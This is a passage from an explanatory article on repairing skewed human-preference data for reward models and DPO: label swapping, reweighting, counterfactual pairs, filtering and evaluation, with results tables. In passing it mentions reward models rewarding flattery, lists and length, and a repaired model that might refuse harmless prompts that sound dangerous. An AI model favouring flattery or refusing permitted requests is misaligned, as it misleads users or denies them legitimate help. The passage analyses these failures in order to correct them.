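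Swapping a pair's label changes the gap in wins between the two kinds of answer by twice as much as deleting the pair. Suppose 2,000 pairs compare a refusal with an unsafe answer, and the unsafe answer wins 1,600 of them. Deleting 1,000 of those wins leaves 600 against 400, so unsafe answers still win 60% of the time. Swapping the same 1,000 labels leaves 600 against 1,400, so unsafe answers win only 30% of the time. For the same reason, a mistaken swap does twice the damage of a mistaken deletion.

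Swapping also replaces the raters' preference with the developer's. One argument for it is that LMArena's visitors voted for the answer they liked, while the people an unsafe answer might harm had no vote. Keeping the votes isn't neutral either, because a model trained on them would answer dangerous requests from everybody. But the relabelled data no longer record what the public preferred, and a developer could use the same technique to erase any preference that was merely inconvenient. Refusals of all kinds distinguished the responses in 16% of LMArena pairs, and some voters were probably right to object to a needless refusal.

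Swapping the preferred and rejected labels in a pair is easiest to defend when a published rule, such as a ban on helping with violence, already determines which response is better. The developer should still read a sample of the pairs before swapping the labels, and publish the original labels beside the new ones.

### Scattered mistakes

Some labels are wrong at random, as when a rater misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) corrects for these during training. The method keeps pairs at full weight when their labels agree with the model and adjusts only the rest. With 10–30% of the labels flipped, the resulting model's answers were preferred in the evaluation to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, which may themselves have contained mistakes.

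One label per pair limits what any such method can recover. In theory, this method can identify flipped labels only where the gap between the two responses' scores is larger than about log n, where n is the number of comparisons. A rough calculation shows why. Under Bradley-Terry, the response that scores m points lower still wins some comparisons honestly:

expected honest upsets = n / (1 + eᵐ)

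In 10,000 comparisons with a gap of 3 points, we would expect about 470 upsets, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from labelling mistakes. The expected number falls below one only when the gap exceeds about 9.2, the natural log of 10,000. Few real pairs have a gap that large, so a second judgement of the doubtful pairs would often be more useful than a better algorithm.

The method also depends on the model being right more often than the labels it contradicts. If the model has already learned to favour lists, pairs in which a list won for no good reason match its predictions and keep their full weight. A minority's sincere choices, however, may look like errors.

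### Adding pairs in which the trait loses

When reward models have learned a shortcut, a developer can add pairs that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the trait and asked GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to add it. They left the chosen response unchanged and still labelled it as better. To keep the training data from becoming too artificial, they mixed in ordinary LMArena pairs, then trained the existing reward models further on the mixture.

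Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and only 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favoured lists or flattery more than people did. This explanation is likely because the trait appears only in the rejected responses of the pairs, so a model trained on them learns that the trait is bad rather than irrelevant. A developer who wanted the model to ignore the trait could add it to the chosen response in an equal number of pairs, so that it no longer predicted the label. For lists, even ignoring the trait would be wrong, because people chose the list about 90% of the time.

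The researchers then trained the reward models on the added pairs for length, jargon and vagueness together. The models' rate of choosing the longer answer fell from 60% to 45%, still well above the 34% for people. Their rate of choosing the answer with more jargon fell from 48% to 23%, close to the 21% for people. Their RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%. GPT-4o wrote both the added pairs and the test pairs, so some of the improvement may come from the models learning to detect GPT-4o's way of exaggerating a trait.

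This approach requires the developer to know which traits to look for. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose them. The model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests a behaviour that might explain the difference. The suggestion is then tested by rewriting both responses. Adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. Even after the language model was trained on the results of such tests, its suggestions passed both checks only 38–48% of the time, so a developer can't rely on them without testing.

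He and colleagues make the repair data by writing a suspicious behaviour into the rejected response, then checking that the chosen response is still better. This check matters because the added behaviour can improve the rejected response. If the rewrite adds a useful example, the old label may now be wrong, and training on the pair would penalise useful examples.

### What deletion removes

Simply deleting the biased pairs may discard too much data if the trait is common. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues lost 57% of their UltraFeedback pairs when they deleted every pair with bold text or a list. The table compares the reward model trained on the remaining pairs with one trained on all the pairs and with an alternative that deletes nothing. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench, excluding test pairs where formatting might decide the result.

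| Training | Chose bold | Chose the list | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| All pairs, with a separate format score | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion removed the bias here, although bold text still won 57.5% of the time in the researchers' other experiment with filtered data. Deletion also made the reward model worse at everything else. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the smaller dataset. The kind of pair deleted may matter too, since requests for instructions or comparisons tend to produce lists. Training on a random 43% of the pairs would distinguish between the two explanations.

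The alternative gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and fits their sum to the labels. Training penalises the quality score for rising or falling with the number of bold words or list items, so the format score has to account for any preference for them. The developer then discards the format score and trains the language model on quality alone. Bold text is so rare that many training batches contain none, which made the penalty unstable until the researchers skipped it for those batches. Like the per-rater bias terms in BA-DPO, this works only for traits the developer has named.

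### How clear-cut pairs lose the contested ones

Developers often filter for quality by keeping only pairs with a clear winner. This removes errors, but it also removes questions on which people disagree. Suppose half of a dataset consists of factual questions on which 95% of raters agree, and the other half consists of requests for advice on which raters split 60–40. Three raters judge each pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. About 86% of the factual pairs survive, but only 28% of the advice pairs do, so advice shrinks from half of the dataset to a quarter. Among the surviving advice pairs, the minority's answer wins 23% of the time instead of 40%.

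Filtering preference data with a reward model can remove a minority's choices entirely. This happens when annotators disagree on a question, the reward model scores the majority's answer higher, and the developer deletes every pair that contradicts the model.

A large reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses isn't a reliable sign of a useful pair, even when the only aim is a higher benchmark score. Djuhera and colleagues filtered HelpSteer3, a newer NVIDIA dataset, in two ways. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the largest gaps lowered average scores by 1.1 points for a Llama model and 0.7 for a Qwen model. Keeping every pair in which the chosen response scored higher, by any margin, raised them by 0.7 and 0.4. The gap filter probably kept fewer pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

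### Changing the weights instead

A developer can also keep every pair and change how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) calculated a weight for each pair in the Skywork data from that pair's effect on RM-Bench, a test for style bias. RM-Bench presents each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Its pairs are easy when the right answer has the more elaborate style and hard when the wrong answer does.

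The researchers first trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B in the ordinary way. They made many small random changes to its weights and recorded how its loss on each training pair varied with its loss on the easy, normal and hard test pairs. From these relationships they calculated how much more or less to count each training pair so that the model would do better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones. Then they trained a new model with the training pairs weighted accordingly.

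| Test pairs | Ordinary training | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, style favours the right answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal, same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard, style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three kinds of pairs, so the 14-point loss on easy pairs isn't necessarily a fault. The difference between easy and hard pairs fell from 45 points to 17, but overall accuracy didn't improve, so the new weights reduced the reliance on style without making the model better at judging content. The weights also worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for a Llama model, which suggests that a developer could calculate them once on a model that needs little compute and reuse them for others.

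### Mixing datasets

Mixing in another dataset can fill a gap if that dataset covers it, but the two may contain opposite preferences, as HH-RLHF and LMArena do on refusals. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of what different sources contribute. It used DPO to tune the same 13-billion-parameter model separately on each of 14 datasets. The model's average score across six areas was 56.8 before tuning, 61.0 after UltraFeedback and 51.5 after a 2024 release of LMArena votes, which cut its safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. Dataset size was a poor guide to the average score, since HelpSteer's 9,270 pairs gave 58.0 and HH-RLHF's 158,530 gave 58.1.

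Ivison and colleagues concluded that which response was chosen and which was rejected mattered more than the quality of the responses themselves. When they divided UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the responses, the averages hardly differed: 57.3 for strong models, 58.1 for middling ones and 57.5 for weak ones. This supports the part of their conclusion about response quality. But picking the winner by an average of GPT-4's separate ratings, instead of its one overall score, changed the result by only 0.7 points, which gives little support to the claim that the choice mattered more. The source of the prompts made a larger difference than either, with averages from 56.7 to 58.9.

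Later work suggests that response quality matters more. Pan and colleagues, also using UltraFeedback, raised win rates by 10.7 points just by improving the chosen responses. They ranked responses individually, whereas Ivison and colleagues grouped them by the model that wrote them, and a weak model can still write a good answer to a prompt. The tests also differed, and Pan and colleagues' largest gains were in open-ended answers, not general knowledge. The 2024 result is therefore a poor reason to put less effort into response quality.

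Djuhera and colleagues compared five open datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a set of code comparisons. Deleting the pairs in which an independent reward model scored the rejected response higher raised the average score by 0.5 to 1.5 points for every dataset and both main test models.

They then built a mixture called UltraMix. For the first version, they removed duplicates and kept pairs with a well-written prompt, a chosen response with a fairly high score, and a preference that matched the reward model's. This left 170,000 pairs, but too few of some kinds. By one of the paper's counts, requests for information fell from 38% in TuluDPO to 31%, and reasoning from 9% to 6%. The researchers added 17,000 pairs, chiefly for maths and code, and then 3,000 information and reasoning pairs whose prompts were only of average quality. The table gives the average over 14 benchmarks.

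| Preference data | Pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO, the best single dataset | About 273,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| First UltraMix | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more maths and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

The final mixture beat TuluDPO on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, with 30% fewer pairs. The last 3,000 pairs helped all eight a little, although a stricter quality filter would have rejected many of them. The effect of a filter also depended on the dataset. Using the agreement filter alone on the combined datasets gave the Llama model a score of 51.74, lower than with unfiltered TuluDPO, but using the same filter on TuluDPO raised the score to 54.94.

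UltraMix is a better dataset for these 14 benchmarks, which cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and following instructions, but they don't measure whether it is less skewed. About 81% of its pairs come from TuluDPO, and Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits its sources' gaps and biases. The pairs were filtered with FsfairX, a reward model that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues had tested for format bias. It scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of their pairs. Keeping the pairs whose labels matched its scores may have strengthened a preference for bold text, which the benchmarks would be unlikely to reveal.

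### Collecting what is missing

If the original responses were too alike, the developer needs new ones. One way to get them is to ask a model for several responses that reflect different values, and another is to select good but rare responses, as DivPO does. If a group of raters is missing, the developer has to recruit them, because a language model playing a Hindi speaker, for example, would only reproduce what its training data contain about Hindi speakers.

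The new collection can be small if it targets what the dataset lacks. Movva and colleagues estimated how much individual raters in the Community Alignment dataset preferred paragraphs to lists, starting from the average preference and adjusting it with each rater's own choices. Using sixteen conversations per rater improved predictions of that rater's other choices by about 1.1 points of AUC. With only a few conversations per rater, choosing the ones where the responses differed most in format worked better than choosing at random.

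Within a group, about 100 independent comparisons between responses that differ in the relevant trait are enough to estimate how often the response with that trait is preferred, give or take ten percentage points. About 400 comparisons reduce the margin to five points.

### How to judge a repair

A held-out part of the original dataset is the wrong test of a repair, because its labels share the skew. Tested on the original LMArena votes, the reward model trained on the swapped labels would seem to have become worse at judging refusals. Leaderboards based on those votes have the same problem. When Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's ratings with the swapped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112, roughly the difference between winning 50% and 66% of comparisons against the same opponent. A developer who repaired the training data but still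 chose models by the original ratings would be selecting for the same skew.

The repair also has to be tested on a benchmark that wasn't used to design it. Wang and colleagues calculated their weights from RM-Bench, so a higher score there is only weak evidence that the improvement carries over. On RewardBench 2, which they used for validation, the reweighted model lost 1.4 points. A developer who looked only at RM-Bench would have chosen a more detailed version, with separate targets for chat, code, maths and two kinds of safety prompt. That version raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

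Removing one skew can create another. Wang and colleagues' first set of weights caused accuracy to collapse on safety prompts that a model should answer, although the overall score fell by only 0.4 points. Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, they could trace most of the damage to a small class of training pairs, and they confirmed the cause with an experiment that changed how those pairs counted. After any repair, a developer should therefore rerun the tests for every known bias, including those the repair wasn't meant to affect. For example, after swapping labels in favour of refusals, a developer should check whether the model now refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

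Results also need to be reported by group, because overall accuracy can hide a group's losses. If a group supplies 10% of the test pairs, a gain of just over one point for everyone else offsets a ten-point loss for that group. With only 100 pairs from a group, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test set needs several hundred pairs from every group that the repair might affect.
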